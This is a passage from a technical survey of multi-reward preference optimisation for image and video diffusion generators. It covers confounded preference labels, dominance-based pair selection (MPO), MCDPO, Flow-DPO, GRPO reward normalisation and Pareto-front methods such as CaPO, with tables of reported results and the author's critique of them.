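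Some methods also score videos before they are finished, and for these, accuracy on finished videos can be misleading. Liu and colleagues used a motion reward to steer a generator while it was still removing noise. Judged by VideoReward, the steered output beat the unsteered output 74.6% of the time when the reward model was trained on noisy videos, but only 38.6% of the time when it was trained on clean ones, so steering with the clean-video model made the output worse. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) therefore reports accuracy on 4,800 unseen pairs separately for different noise levels, along with the results of training the generator Wan2.1 with each competing reward model. Its reward led to higher HPSv3 scores during training than a rival, PAVRM, but HPSv3 evaluates still images, so this result alone doesn't show whether the movement improved.

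## Confounded preferences and training on pairs where no dimension loses

Researchers can also use a reward model with separate scores to choose the pairs a generator trains on. Xu and colleagues designed VisionReward's training method to leave out confounded pairs such as the two cup videos, where people prefer video A even though the arm in it jerks.

### When a preference label lowers a quality

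A single confounded pair does little harm, because many other pairs will favour smooth movement. A quality suffers when the preferred outputs are worse on it on average. Suppose that people's choices depend on the difference in text alignment, with weight $w_a$, and on the difference in motion quality, with weight $w_m$. Suppose too that both differences have the same spread and follow normal distributions, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. The winners then have worse motion on average exactly when

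$$w_m + \rho\,w_a < 0$$

If people care four times as much about alignment as about motion, this happens when $\rho$ is below −0.25. A correlation that negative is plausible for video, because showing three actions takes more movement than showing one, and a weak generator makes more mistakes when more things move. Training on such pairs teaches the generator to follow the prompt more closely but makes its motion less smooth.

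If the two qualities were uncorrelated, the winner would still have worse motion in 42% of pairs, but the other 58% would outweigh them, so motion would improve, though more slowly than it could. Conflicts within individual pairs therefore make a quality worse overall only when the two qualities trade off against each other and people strongly favour the other one.

"Confounding" has a different meaning in statistics, where a confounder is a third factor that affects both a supposed cause and its effect. For example, the strength of the generator affects both how fine a video's details are and how much people like the video. A confounded preference can occur without such a factor. If both videos come from the same generator, differences between generators can't be a confounder, but the preferred video may still have the jerking arm.

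### Evidence from Pick-a-Pic

Xu and colleagues looked for confounded preferences in 10,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. They used VisionReward to score the preferred and rejected images on all 18 sub-dimensions and compared the share of questions each group passed. They then trained the image generator SDXL with ordinary Diffusion-DPO and scored its images for the same 10,000 prompts before and after training. The trained model improved on aesthetic qualities but became somewhat less safe and made more errors in human bodies.

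The drops seem to be small. In a separate test on DrawBench, a standard prompt set, training on Pick-a-Pic labels moved the safety and emotion score from −0.008 to −0.009 and left fidelity, the dimension that includes bodies, at 0.009. An average over a whole dimension can hide a loss on one sub-dimension, so the two results are compatible. But VisionReward also scores some of these details poorly, especially hands.

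*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares the human labels in Pick-a-Pic with four automatic scores. The correlation with the human label was 0.26 for PickScore, 0.13 for CLIP, 0.10 for HPSv2 and 0.01 for a score of aesthetic quality. A correlation near zero means that the labels favor neither higher nor lower aesthetic scores, though the paper takes the last figure as proof of a conflict. Its results fit the first reading. After ordinary DPO on the human labels, Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat its original version on aesthetics for 65% of the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, and SDXL did so for 49%.

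The team also tracked training on pairs where the human label and the aesthetic score disagree. The DPO model's agreement with the aesthetic score fell to 35%, which they describe as active degradation. But on these pairs, disagreeing with the aesthetic score means agreeing with the human label, so 35% agreement with the score is 65% agreement with the label. Any model that learned the human labels would show the same drop.

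### Selecting pairs by dominance

One output dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension. Xu and colleagues train only on such pairs. They call the method MPO, for multi-objective preference optimisation in the first version of the paper and multi-dimensional preference optimisation in the fourth. It has four steps:

1. The generator makes several outputs for each prompt.
2. VisionReward answers its checklist questions about each output and adds up the weighted answers within each dimension.
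3. The method compares every two outputs for the same prompt and keeps the pair if one dominates the other.
4. The generator trains on these pairs with the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss.

People label no pairs at this stage. Their judgements enter only through VisionReward's answers and weights.

Here is an invented example for the cup prompt, with three videos that tie on all other dimensions:

| Video | Text alignment | Quality | Stability | Total |
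|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all three actions, jerking arm | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| B: smooth, but she never sets the cup down | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| C: she only picks the cup up | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

If pairs were ranked by total score, DPO would train on three: A over B, A over C and B over C. Under the dominance rule, A is not preferred to either B or C, because both have better quality and stability, so only B over C remains. The generator no longer learns to imitate the jerking arm, but the training data also loses the only video that shows everything in the prompt. This loss is greatest for prompts that are hard to satisfy, where the one output that matches the whole prompt may well have a flaw elsewhere.

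### How many pairs survive

For SDXL, the team generated eight images for each of 63,165 prompts, which gave 28 possible pairs per prompt and 1.77 million in total. In about 760,000 of these pairs, one image dominated the other, and nearly every prompt had at least one such pair. For the video generator CogVideoX-2B, the team generated four videos for each of about 22,000 prompts and kept about 9,400 of the 132,000 possible pairs.

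If the dimensions were independent and never tied, the chance that one output in a pair dominates the other would be $2 \times (1/2)^n$ for $n$ dimensions. Safety has no effect on the video score, which leaves eight dimensions for video.

| | Dimensions | Possible pairs | Expected if independent | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5 | 1.77 million | 111,000 (6%) | 760,000 (43%) |
| Videos | 8 | 132,000 | 1,000 (0.8%) | 9,400 (7%) |

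The method kept seven times as many image pairs and nine times as many video pairs as would be expected if the dimensions were independent. This is partly because good qualities tend to occur together. Ties also raise the count, since an output that ties on a dimension hasn't lost on it. If two images tied half the time on each dimension except alignment, where they never tied, one image would dominate the other in 32% of pairs even if the dimensions were independent.

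The video figure may understate how common dominance is. In a later experiment, Xu and colleagues also required a minimum difference in total score. If they used a similar threshold here, it would have removed some dominant pairs.

### Results on SDXL

The team compared MPO with ordinary DPO trained on about the same number of pairs, which came from either Pick-a-Pic's human labels or HPSv2's scores. The first four columns are VisionReward's own scores on DrawBench.

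| Training of SDXL | Composition | Quality | Fidelity | Safety and emotion | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.550 | 0.009 | −0.008 | 0.282 | 22.25 |
| DPO, Pick-a-Pic labels | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.009 | −0.009 | 0.286 | 22.45 |
| DPO, HPSv2 scores | 0.874 | 0.630 | 0.010 | −0.004 | 0.292 | 22.58 |
| MPO, VisionReward | 0.894 | 0.670 | 0.017 | −0.001 | 0.289 | 22.61 |

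MPO scores highest on every measure except HPSv2's own score. But training on HPSv2, which gives only a single score, also raised all four dimensions, so using a single score did not make any of them worse here. Human raters preferred the MPO model's images, though this comparison changes both the scorer and the rule for choosing pairs.

A second experiment isolates the dominance rule by using VisionReward to choose both sets of pairs. One set contains pairs with a large enough difference in total score, and the other contains dominant pairs. The two trained models scored the same on CLIP (0.278) and HPSv2 (0.291). The model trained on dominant pairs scored higher on aesthetics (5.719 vs. 5.664) and PickScore (22.505 vs. 22.227). The model trained on total-score pairs had a slightly lower PickScore than the untrained SDXL. Neither PickScore nor the aesthetic score was used to choose the pairs,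 so this is decent evidence for the dominance rule, although the differences are small.

### Results on CogVideoX

With the larger video generator CogVideoX-5B, the team used about 5,000 pairs for each rule. VisionReward's scores after training were:

| Training of CogVideoX-5B | Overall | Alignment | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.303 | 1.733 | 0.053 |
| DPO on the total score | 4.515 | 1.697 | 0.034 |
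| MPO | 4.573 | 1.766 | 0.042 |

Ordinary DPO raised the overall score but lowered text alignment, which is the failure MPO is meant to prevent. MPO raised both, with an overall gain of 0.270 points, compared with 0.212 for DPO.

The two training sets were probably less different than the comparison suggests. By the team's count, the DPO set apparently contained 3,814 dominant pairs and 1,456 others, so about 72% of it met MPO's condition. This makes sense, because a video with a much higher total score is usually better on most dimensions. To get equal numbers of pairs, Xu and colleagues also set different minimum gaps in total score, 0.8 for DPO and 0.6 for MPO. MPO did better despite accepting smaller gaps, but they report only one result for each rule, so chance could account for some of its 0.058-point lead.

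Stricter versions of the rule did worse. Requiring the winner to be at least as good as the loser on every dimension gave an overall score of 4.573, compared with 4.539 for every sub-dimension and 4.514 for every question. The strictest rule therefore did no better than ordinary DPO. (The first version of the paper gives 4.514 for sub-dimensions.) A likely reason is that fewer pairs pass a strict rule, so the team had to accept smaller differences in quality to fill the training set. The first version reports a threshold of only 0.4 for sub-dimensions. The finer rules also depend on more of the network's individual answers, many of which are wrong.

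The team chose training pairs for CogVideoX-2B by dominance, using two reward models. Pairs chosen with VisionReward raised the preservation score from 0.584 to 0.661 and the physics score from 0.323 to 0.337. Pairs chosen with VideoScore lowered them to 0.557 and 0.319. Dominance on a weak reward model's scores evidently does not guarantee improvement. The VBench results with VisionReward were mixed. The scene score rose from 55.6 to 57.6, human action hardly changed, and appearance style slipped from 24.20 to 24.02.

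People also compared the videos for prompt match, realism and visual appeal. The VisionReward version had a win rate about 27% higher than the original generator's. Xu and colleagues report in the published abstract that its pairwise win rate was 31.6% higher than the VideoScore version's. These comparisons are the best evidence that training with VisionReward produces videos people like better, but they don't test dominance itself, because the VideoScore version used the same selection rule.

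### What the dominance rule leaves unprotected

Most of the scores above come from VisionReward, which also chose the training pairs. For CogVideoX-2B, the team also saved a checkpoint every 40 steps and kept the one with the highest VisionReward score on a validation set. If VisionReward fails to detect some kind of flaw, training can exploit that failure and the score will still go up.

The dynamic score fell in both video experiments even though no winner in the training data had a lower dynamic score than its loser. Two videos often tie on camera movement, and training on such a pair doesn't teach the generator to preserve it. If the winners are also steadier and keep their shapes better, the generator can learn to make videos steadier by reducing movement. On CogVideoX-5B, the score fell by 0.011 points with MPO and 0.019 with DPO, so excluding pairs where the winner is worse on any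 dimension seems to have reduced the decline without preventing it.

Dominance compares weighted sums, so it ignores questions with zero weight, such as those about clarity, safety and object movement. A winner can therefore be blurrier, more violent or more static than the loser. Qualities outside the checklist, such as whether a face shows the right emotion, also stay confounded. Within a dimension, a good answer can offset a bad one, so a winner can have better lighting but worse colours.

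The rule also gives trivial dimensions too much influence. Composition counts for very little in the video score, but the rule discards a pair for a loss on composition just as it does for a loss on alignment. Suppose one video meets the whole prompt and another fails it completely. If only the second gets a yes on "Is the composition aesthetically pleasing?", which is worth 0.035 points, the rule discards the pair. The network answers this question correctly only 50.8% of the time. If its answers were coin flips, the rule would discard a quarter of all otherwise dominant pairs because of this question alone. Ignoring losses of up to 0.05 points would avoid this, but it would also let through small real losses.

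### Filtering against conditioning

Jang and colleagues tested filtering independently. They gave every pair in Pick-a-Pic five labels: the original human choice and one label each from PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP and the aesthetic score. Only 18% of the pairs had no conflict between these labels, so they trained every version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 18% of the data. The table shows the percentage of each trained model's images that scored higher than the original model's.

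| Training | PickScore | Aesthetics | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 75.1 | 62.6 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 68.1 |
| DPO, conflict-free pairs | 83.6 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 62.8 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| DPO, conflicting pairs | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 61.9 |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 86.2 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 57.6 | 82.9 | 76.7 |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs | 85.2 | 83.2 | 89.4 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 74.3 |

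With the same number of pairs, filtering improved all six measures. Four of them were also used to choose the pairs, but ImageReward and MPS were not, and they rose by 17 and 9 points. This effect is larger and better controlled than any in the VisionReward experiments. But it doesn't prove that removing trade-offs caused the gain. When five labels agree, the preferred image is probably better by a wide margin and the human label is less likely to be a mistake, so cleaner labels could explain much of the improvement.

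The last two rows show the team's own method, MCDPO, which keeps the conflicting pairs. It gives the generator a list $\gamma$ that states, for each dimension, whether the first image wins, loses or ties. Write $h(x \mid \gamma)$ for DPO's expression for the reward, $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, with the list as an extra input to the trained model only. The loss for images A and B is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h(A \mid \gamma) - h(B \mid \gamma)\big) + \log\sigma\big(h(B \mid -\gamma) - h(A \mid -\gamma)\big)\Big]$$

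For the cup videos, A's list would be "text alignment: win, motion: lose". The model learns to prefer A when given that list and B when given the opposite list, $-\gamma$. Neither video is better overall, so the jerking arm becomes an example of losing on motion. To generate a new image, the user asks for a win on every dimension. This worked even for the model trained only on conflicting pairs, which had never been trained on that combination.

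MCDPO has the highest average in the table, but it does worse than ordinary DPO on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Filtered DPO is the only method that beats ordinary DPO on every measure, so someone who cares most about matching the prompt might prefer it.

The drop on CLIP partly reflects how easy aesthetics is to learn. Once the model is confident about one dimension, the loss becomes small and the harder dimensions have little influence. Jang and colleagues counter this by randomly setting entries in the list to "tie" during training. Without this step, the aesthetic win rate rose to 96.0% and CLIP fell to 49.2%, slightly worse than the original generator. They also reversed some of the CLIP drop during generation. Layout takes shape in the early denoising steps and fine detail in the later ones, so they set aesthetics to "tie" for the first 25 steps and "win"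 for the last 25. The CLIP win rate rose to 59.6%, while aesthetics fell only to 90.6%.

In a human comparison of five models on 100 prompts, MCDPO had the best average rank, 2.14, followed by DSPO at 2.90. The comparison did not include filtered DPO. MCDPO depends on the accuracy of the four automatic scores, as the team acknowledges, and so does the filter.

### Consensus selection in MIRA

*MIRA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to videos of hands handling objects, scoring each video with three rewards. The 2D reward covers picture quality and prompt match. The 3D reward measures how well a reconstruction of the scene, built from the video's frames, reproduces those frames. The 4D reward compares the movement of the hands and the scene with a real recording of the same action.

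The three scores have very different scales, so MIRA uses only how each reward ranks the candidate videos for a given prompt and starting image. A video can become the winner of a training pair if at least two rewards rank it best and none ranks it worst. A video can become the loser if at least two rewards rank it worst and none ranks it best. MIRA discards any group of candidates that doesn't have exactly one of each.

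Suppose a group contains videos X, Y and Z:

| Reward | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | X | Y | Z |
| 3D | X | Z | Y |
| 4D | Y | X | Z |

X qualifies as the winner because it has two votes for it and none against, and Z qualifies as the loser because it has two votes against it and none for. MIRA trains on X over Z, and X ranks above Z on all three rewards. With three candidates, the voting rule guarantees that the winner dominates the loser in this way. With four or more it doesn't, because both can be in the middle of one ranking, in either order.

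On groups of three, any two of the rewards agreed on 61% to 63% of preferences, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The filter kept 71% of the data, whereas it would have kept 36% if the three rankings were independent.

The team trained the generator Wan2.2 on recordings of hand movements and then continued with DPO. They compared the results by Fréchet video distance, a measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones, where lower is better:

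| Version | Fréchet video distance | Hand position error |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 201.0 | 39.0 |
| MIRA | 177.5 | 37.2 |
| MIRA without the consensus filter | 187.2 | 37.9 |
| MIRA without rankings | 203.0 | 37.6 |

The filter accounts for about 10 of the 24 points of improvement in Fréchet distance. This distance isn't one of MIRA's rewards, so the result is less circular than evaluating VisionReward's training with VisionReward itself. The hand error, by contrast, is closer to what the 4D reward measures. Using rankings mattered even more than filtering, since without them the Fréchet distance was slightly worse than before preference training. This suggests that differences in scale between rewards can be as harmful as conflicts between them.

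But MIRA's rewards are broad, so much of the confounding remains inside them. The 2D reward averages six measures of picture and motion quality and weights that average four times as heavily as prompt match. A video can therefore get the 2D reward's vote because it is smooth, even if it follows the prompt less well than its rivals. The 4D reward also needs a real recording for every training example, which makes the method hard to apply to prompts such as "a dragon drinking tea".

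### Correcting labels instead of discarding pairs

Other methods keep the conflicting pairs and treat their labels as unreliable. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that reducing several qualities to one label produces conflicting gradients (the corrections that training makes to the generator's weights). Their method, Semi-DPO, starts with a clean set of pairs on which several reward models agree, then gives the other pairs new labels that depend on the denoising step. Labels that vary by step fit the observation that layout and detail take shape at different times, since one image could be the better example for the early steps and the other for the late ones. Because the clean set depends on agreement among reward models, Semi-DPO inherits any preference they share.

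In *α-DPO*, Li, Yang and colleagues change the loss instead. They show that the usual DPO objective is sensitive to mislabelled pairs and to pairs that reflect one person's unusual taste, and they replace it with one that reduces the influence of such pairs. This suits random errors better than systematic trade-offs. If most annotators prefer a beautiful image to an accurate one, the confounded label is the majority opinion, so a loss that reduces the influence of unusual labels would not correct for it.

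Systematic errors are also a danger when a model supplies the labels, as VisionReward does in MPO. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) combines a limited number of human labels with many model labels and corrects for the models' bias. In one test, the artificial labels favoured animated images over photorealistic ones. The corrected method outperformed ordinary DPO, and its lead was among the largest with this kind of bias. With random errors its lead was slight, at 21.65 against 21.56 when half the artificial labels were wrong. A dominance filter does not correct for bias in the labels. If VisionReward scored animated images higher than photorealistic ones on every dimension, the animated images would dominate and MPO would train on those pairs.

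A label for a whole video can also reward its worse parts, as when the preferred clip is better in its first half but worse in its second. *DenseDPO* (2025) uses separate labels for short segments of a video. Merging these into one label per clip by majority vote lowered the results to about the level of ordinary whole-clip labels, so the benefit came from the finer labels and not from more careful annotators. *DenseDPO* also found that training on half the labels worked clearly better than training on all of them with 40% reversed, which supports discarding doubtful pairs if enough good ones remain.

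## Training a generator on several rewards at once

Dominance filtering keeps trade-offs out of the training data. Most teams leave them in and combine the rewards in a weighted sum (linear scalarisation), as VisionReward does to compute its total score. A gain on one dimension can then offset a loss on another. With equal weights on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, a generator that loses one point on text alignment but gains half a point on each of the others receives the same total reward.

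### Flow-DPO with equal weights

Liu and colleagues adapted DPO to rectified flow and called their version Flow-DPO. They scored the videos in their preference dataset with VideoReward, averaged each video's three scores, and chose the video with the higher average as the winner of each pair. Video A, with its jerking arm, would still win its pair if it led by 1.5 on text alignment but trailed by 0.7 on motion and 0.4 on visual quality.

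The team compared a constant penalty of $\beta$ for moving away from the original model with a varying penalty of $\beta(1-t)^2$, which falls from 81% of $\beta$ at $t = 0.1$ to 1% at $t = 0.9$.

The table shows each trained generator's win rate (%) against the original on the VideoGen-Eval prompts, as judged by VideoReward. The last column is the total VBench score, which doesn't depend on VideoReward.

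| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.19 |
| Ordinary training on the winners only | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 82.31 |
| Training weighted by reward (Flow-RWR) | 59.1 | 69.7 | 48.4 | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, varying penalty | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant penalty | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 83.41 |

With the varying penalty, the generator wins about 90% of comparisons on visual and motion quality but only 28% on text alignment. With the constant penalty, it wins 68% on text alignment, but motion quality improves less. Liu and colleagues suspect that the varying penalty trains the network unevenly, since the same weights handle every noise level. Large changes at the noisy steps, where layout takes shape, could also easily alter what the video shows.

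The penalty alone doesn't explain the 28%. When the team trained on text alignment only, the version with the varying penalty still beat the original on 56% of prompts. The drop appeared only when gains on the other two rewards could offset it.

Adding rewards doesn't always reduce performance on each one much, though. With the constant penalty, training on all three rewards produced a higher text-alignment win rate (68.3%) than training on text alignment alone (65.5%). On TA-Hard, a set of prompts with more complex content, training on all three did worse, with 73.2% against 84.5%. Judging by the percentages, TA-Hard probably has only about 70 prompts, so this gap comes from roughly eight videos, but it makes sense that a trade-off would appear on the prompts that are hardest to satisfy.

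VideoReward both labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results, so the win rates mainly measure how well the generator learned to raise VideoReward's scores. The constant penalty improves the VBench score by only 0.22 points. A human comparison by Liu and colleagues on VideoGen-Eval supported the same conclusion.

### Flow-NRG: choosing the weights at generation time

Flow-DPO fixes the weights before training, so a user who cares more about motion would need another generator. Flow-NRG, short for noisy reward guidance, leaves the generator unchanged and steers each video while the noise is coming off. At every denoising step except the first, it changes the predicted velocity $v$ to

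$$\tilde v = v - w\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla r(x_t, c)$$

Here $r$ is the weighted sum of the rewards and $c$ is the prompt. The gradient $\nabla r$ is the direction to change the noisy video $x_t$ to raise $r$ fastest, and $w$ sets how strongly it steers the video. In rectified flow, the velocity points from the clean video towards the noise and the generator steps the opposite way, so subtracting the gradient from the velocity moves the video towards a higher reward. The factor $t/(1-t)$ is 9 at $t = 0.9$, 1 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.11 at $t = 0.1$, so most of the steering happens early. It would be infinite at $t = 1$, so the method skips the first step.

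VideoReward can't be used for this because it scores finished videos. Liu and colleagues built a smaller reward model from a few early layers of the generator and trained it on noisy videos. They added the same noise to both videos in a pair and assumed that the preference between them stayed the same. This assumption must fail near $t = 1$, where almost nothing of either video remains.

| Weights (visual : motion : text) | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
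|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 60.6 | 46.5 | 70.4 |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.8 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| 0.5 : 0.5 : 0 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 26.7 |

The figures are again win rates against the original generator. Putting all the weight on text alignment gives 70% on text alignment and 46% on motion. With no weight on text alignment, the rates are 27% and 93%, close to Flow-DPO's result with the varying penalty. That version of Flow-DPO in effect gave text alignment no weight, although its nominal weight was a third.

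The paper labels the whole table as VideoGen-Eval, but the three percentages in the top row are all multiples of 1/71. So are most results on TA-Hard, a harder set of prompts, but not those in the other rows, so the top row may come from TA-Hard. The other three rows show the same trade-off.

Flow-DPO with a constant penalty beats both mixed settings on all three dimensions, so Flow-NRG is a worse way to get a good general-purpose generator. However, Flow-NRG lets one model serve users who want different things.

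### Multi-reward GRPO in LongCat-Video

*LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes how Meituan trained a 13.6-billion-parameter video generator using GRPO and rewards for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. Two models with VideoReward's design, fine-tuned on Meituan's own data, score motion and text alignment. HPSv3 provides two more scores based on individual frames. The first is an average over all frames with the fixed prompt "A high-quality image", so it measures only how good the frames look. The second uses the video's caption and only the best-scoring 30% of frames, because frames from before or after the main action may not match the caption. All four scores have a weight of 1, so HPSv3, which judges still images, accounts for half of the total weight.

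The motion model receives greyscale videos, both in training and in use. The developers found that it otherwise favoured particular colours, which would have let the generator earn motion reward by changing its palette. Greyscale input also delayed overfitting.

For each prompt, the generator makes a group of four videos from the same starting noise. It adds fresh randomness at a single denoising step, which the method picks from the early part of the process, so any difference in reward traces back to that step. The advantage of video $i$ is

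$$A^i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k^i - \mu_k}{\sigma_{\max,k}}$$

where $R_k^i$ is the video's score on reward $k$, $\mu_k$ is the group's average on that reward, and $\sigma_{\max,k}$ is the largest standard deviation of that reward in any group in the batch. Ordinary GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation. If four nearly identical videos score 5.00, 5.01, 5.01 and 5.02, this turns differences of a hundredth of a point, which are probably noise, into advantages of ±1.2. If another group in the batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, LongCat's formula gives ±0.02.

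When the team optimised HPSv3 alone, the generator drifted towards still videos, another case of motion collapse. When they optimised all the rewards together, the videos kept moving. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* attributes this to the motion reward. That is a little surprising, because VideoReward's motion score was highest for frozen copies in the test on edited videos. Fine-tuning may have removed that weakness. The text-alignment reward may also have helped, since VideoReward's text-alignment score fell for frozen copies.

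The report goes further and argues that using several rewards makes reward hacking less likely, because each reward limits how far the generator can exploit the others. *Strong Reward Only*, which works with image generators, finds instead that combining rewards doesn't prevent hacking by itself, and that the outcome depends on how reliable each reward model is. The two positions are compatible, since a motion reward can stop a generator from exploiting HPSv3's insensitivity to movement but can't help with a fault that every reward misses.

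### Normalising before or after adding

Suppose a group of four videos has these scores for image quality and text alignment, and the two rewards are weighted equally. The second-to-last column shows the advantages when GRPO adds the raw scores and then normalises the sum. The last column shows them when GRPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results.

| Video | Image quality | Text alignment | Sum, then normalise | Normalise, then sum |
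|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 | −1.14 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | −0.34 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | +0.25 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.5 | +1.23 | +0.85 |

Image quality varies by several points and text alignment by less than one, so the raw sum ranks the videos by image quality alone. Training on that sum would make videos like video 3 more likely, even though it follows the prompt worst. After normalising each reward separately, video 3's small lead in image quality contributes about +0.4 and its poor text alignment about −1.3, so training makes it less likely. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper about converting written music into computer programs, describes the same problem of a high-variance reward dominating the sum.

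Normalising the sum of the rewards can also hide how much better one output is than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give an example with two pass-or-fail rewards and two groups of two outputs. In each group, the worse output fails both tests. The better output passes one test in the first group and both in the second. GRPO normalises the sum, which gives advantages of ±0.71 in both groups. Normalising each reward before adding them gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second, so passing both tests counts twice as much as passing one. Their method, also called GDPO, does this and then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

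In experiments, language models trained with GDPO did better at tool calling, mathematics and coding than those trained with GRPO. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation was not enough, because in the tool-calling test the model then learned to make correct calls but not to use the required format.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that ordinary GRPO always gives two outputs with the same weighted sum the same advantage, however different their individual scores are, and that normalising each reward before summing generally separates them. But the sum of normalised scores can also hide trade-offs, as an example in the GDPO paper unintentionally shows. Three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The paper predicts that GDPO will give them non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, so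 all three totals are zero.

LongCat's formula has the same limit. Every group in the batch uses the same divisor for a given reward, so the result is the same as adding the raw rewards with weights of $w_k/\sigma_{\max,k}$. Normalisation puts the rewards on a comparable scale, but a gain on one can still offset a loss on another. This trade-off may be acceptable if the scale is sensible. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) trains an image generator on an aesthetic reward and a text-alignment reward together, and reports improvements in both visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt.

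### Letting the reward models vote

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards by majority vote, so a score from 0 to 100 has no more influence than a score from 0 to 1. Four scorers (HPS, CLIP, PickScore and an aesthetic model) each pick the better of two images, and the majority's choice becomes the winner for DPO. If the vote is tied, the formula gives a label of zero and the pair has no effect on training.

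The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat its original version after training with each way of combining the scorers, in per cent.

| How the scorers decide the winner | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of the normalised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

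Normalising helps on every measure, and voting helps further, mostly on CLIP. The gain on CLIP looks too large to come from voting alone. A generator trained only on CLIP's choices had a win rate of just 57.9% on CLIP, and one trained on PickScore's choices lost to the original on PickScore. Evidently the experiments were noisy, or the training didn't work well for some of the scorers.

BalancedDPO also replaces the frozen reference model with the current generator every 100 steps. Without these updates, training on the vote gave 63.0% on HPS and 47.1% on PickScore, both worse than ordinary Diffusion-DPO. The strong results therefore depend on combining the vote with regular updates to the reference model.

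Voting also ignores the size of each difference. If three scorers rate a prettier image slightly higher and a fourth rates it far lower because it matches almost nothing in the prompt, the prettier image still wins. Tamboli and colleagues suggest giving more important scorers greater weight in the vote, which again requires choosing weights.

### Calibrated rewards and Pareto fronts

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, keep more information than a vote does. Their method, CaPO, generates 16 images for each prompt and converts every reward into an expected win rate:

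$$R_{\text{ca}}(x_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The calibrated reward of image $i$ is the average Bradley-Terry probability that it beats each of the other $N-1$ images. If three images score 2, 1 and 0, the best one has a 73% chance of beating the second and an 88% chance of beating the third, so its calibrated reward is 0.81. All calibrated rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a large margin still counts for more than a small one.

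CaPO chooses its training pairs with the help of the Pareto front, the set of results that cannot improve on one dimension without getting worse on another. Here is an invented group of four images:

| Image | Text alignment | Aesthetics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| S | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

No image dominates P or Q, so they form the upper front. R and S dominate nothing and form the lower front. Choosing by the sum would give only one pair, Q over S, and the generator would never learn from P's strong text alignment. CaPO can pair either upper image with either lower one. MPO's dominance rule would exclude two of these four pairs because the preferred image is worse on one reward. Q follows the prompt less well than R, and P is slightly less attractive than S.

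CaPO's loss function limits how far training separates the winner and loser in each pair. The target separation is the difference between their average calibrated rewards. For Q over S the target is 0.35, and separating them further raises the loss. Under DPO, the loss keeps falling as the separation grows, though by less and less.

Lee and colleagues compared the front with a plain sum and with a "rewarded soup", which merges the weights of generators that were each fine-tuned on one reward. These are the average scores for SDXL, all with the CaPO loss:

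| Training | MPS | VQAScore | Aesthetics (VILA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
| Pairs from the sum | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| Rewarded soup | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.259 |
| Pairs from the fronts | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |

Choosing from the fronts scores highest on all three rewards, but its lead over the sum is small compared with the gain from training at all. On Stable Diffusion 3, though, the soup scored slightly higher on MPS. The three scores in the table are also the training rewards. On GenEval, a separate test of whether images contain the requested objects, CaPO raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.59 but did not improve object placement.

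As with Flow-DPO, training on all the rewards at once did little harm to the results on each one. SDXL beat its original version on VQAScore 54.6% of the time after training on all three rewards, compared with 53.2% after training on VQAScore alone. Only the aesthetics win rate was lower, at 79.2% compared with 83.1% after training on aesthetics alone.

*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, had already brought Pareto selection into reinforcement learning for image generators. It selects the Pareto-optimal images in each batch instead of using hand-set weights. Users can also shift the balance between rewards by adding a reward-related prompt when they generate an image. *POCA* (2026) uses Pareto sorting for images that contain writing, where training for correct letters can make the picture less attractive and less faithful to the rest of the prompt. The sorting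 removes training signals that are ambiguous because the rewards disagree.

### A separate target for each prompt

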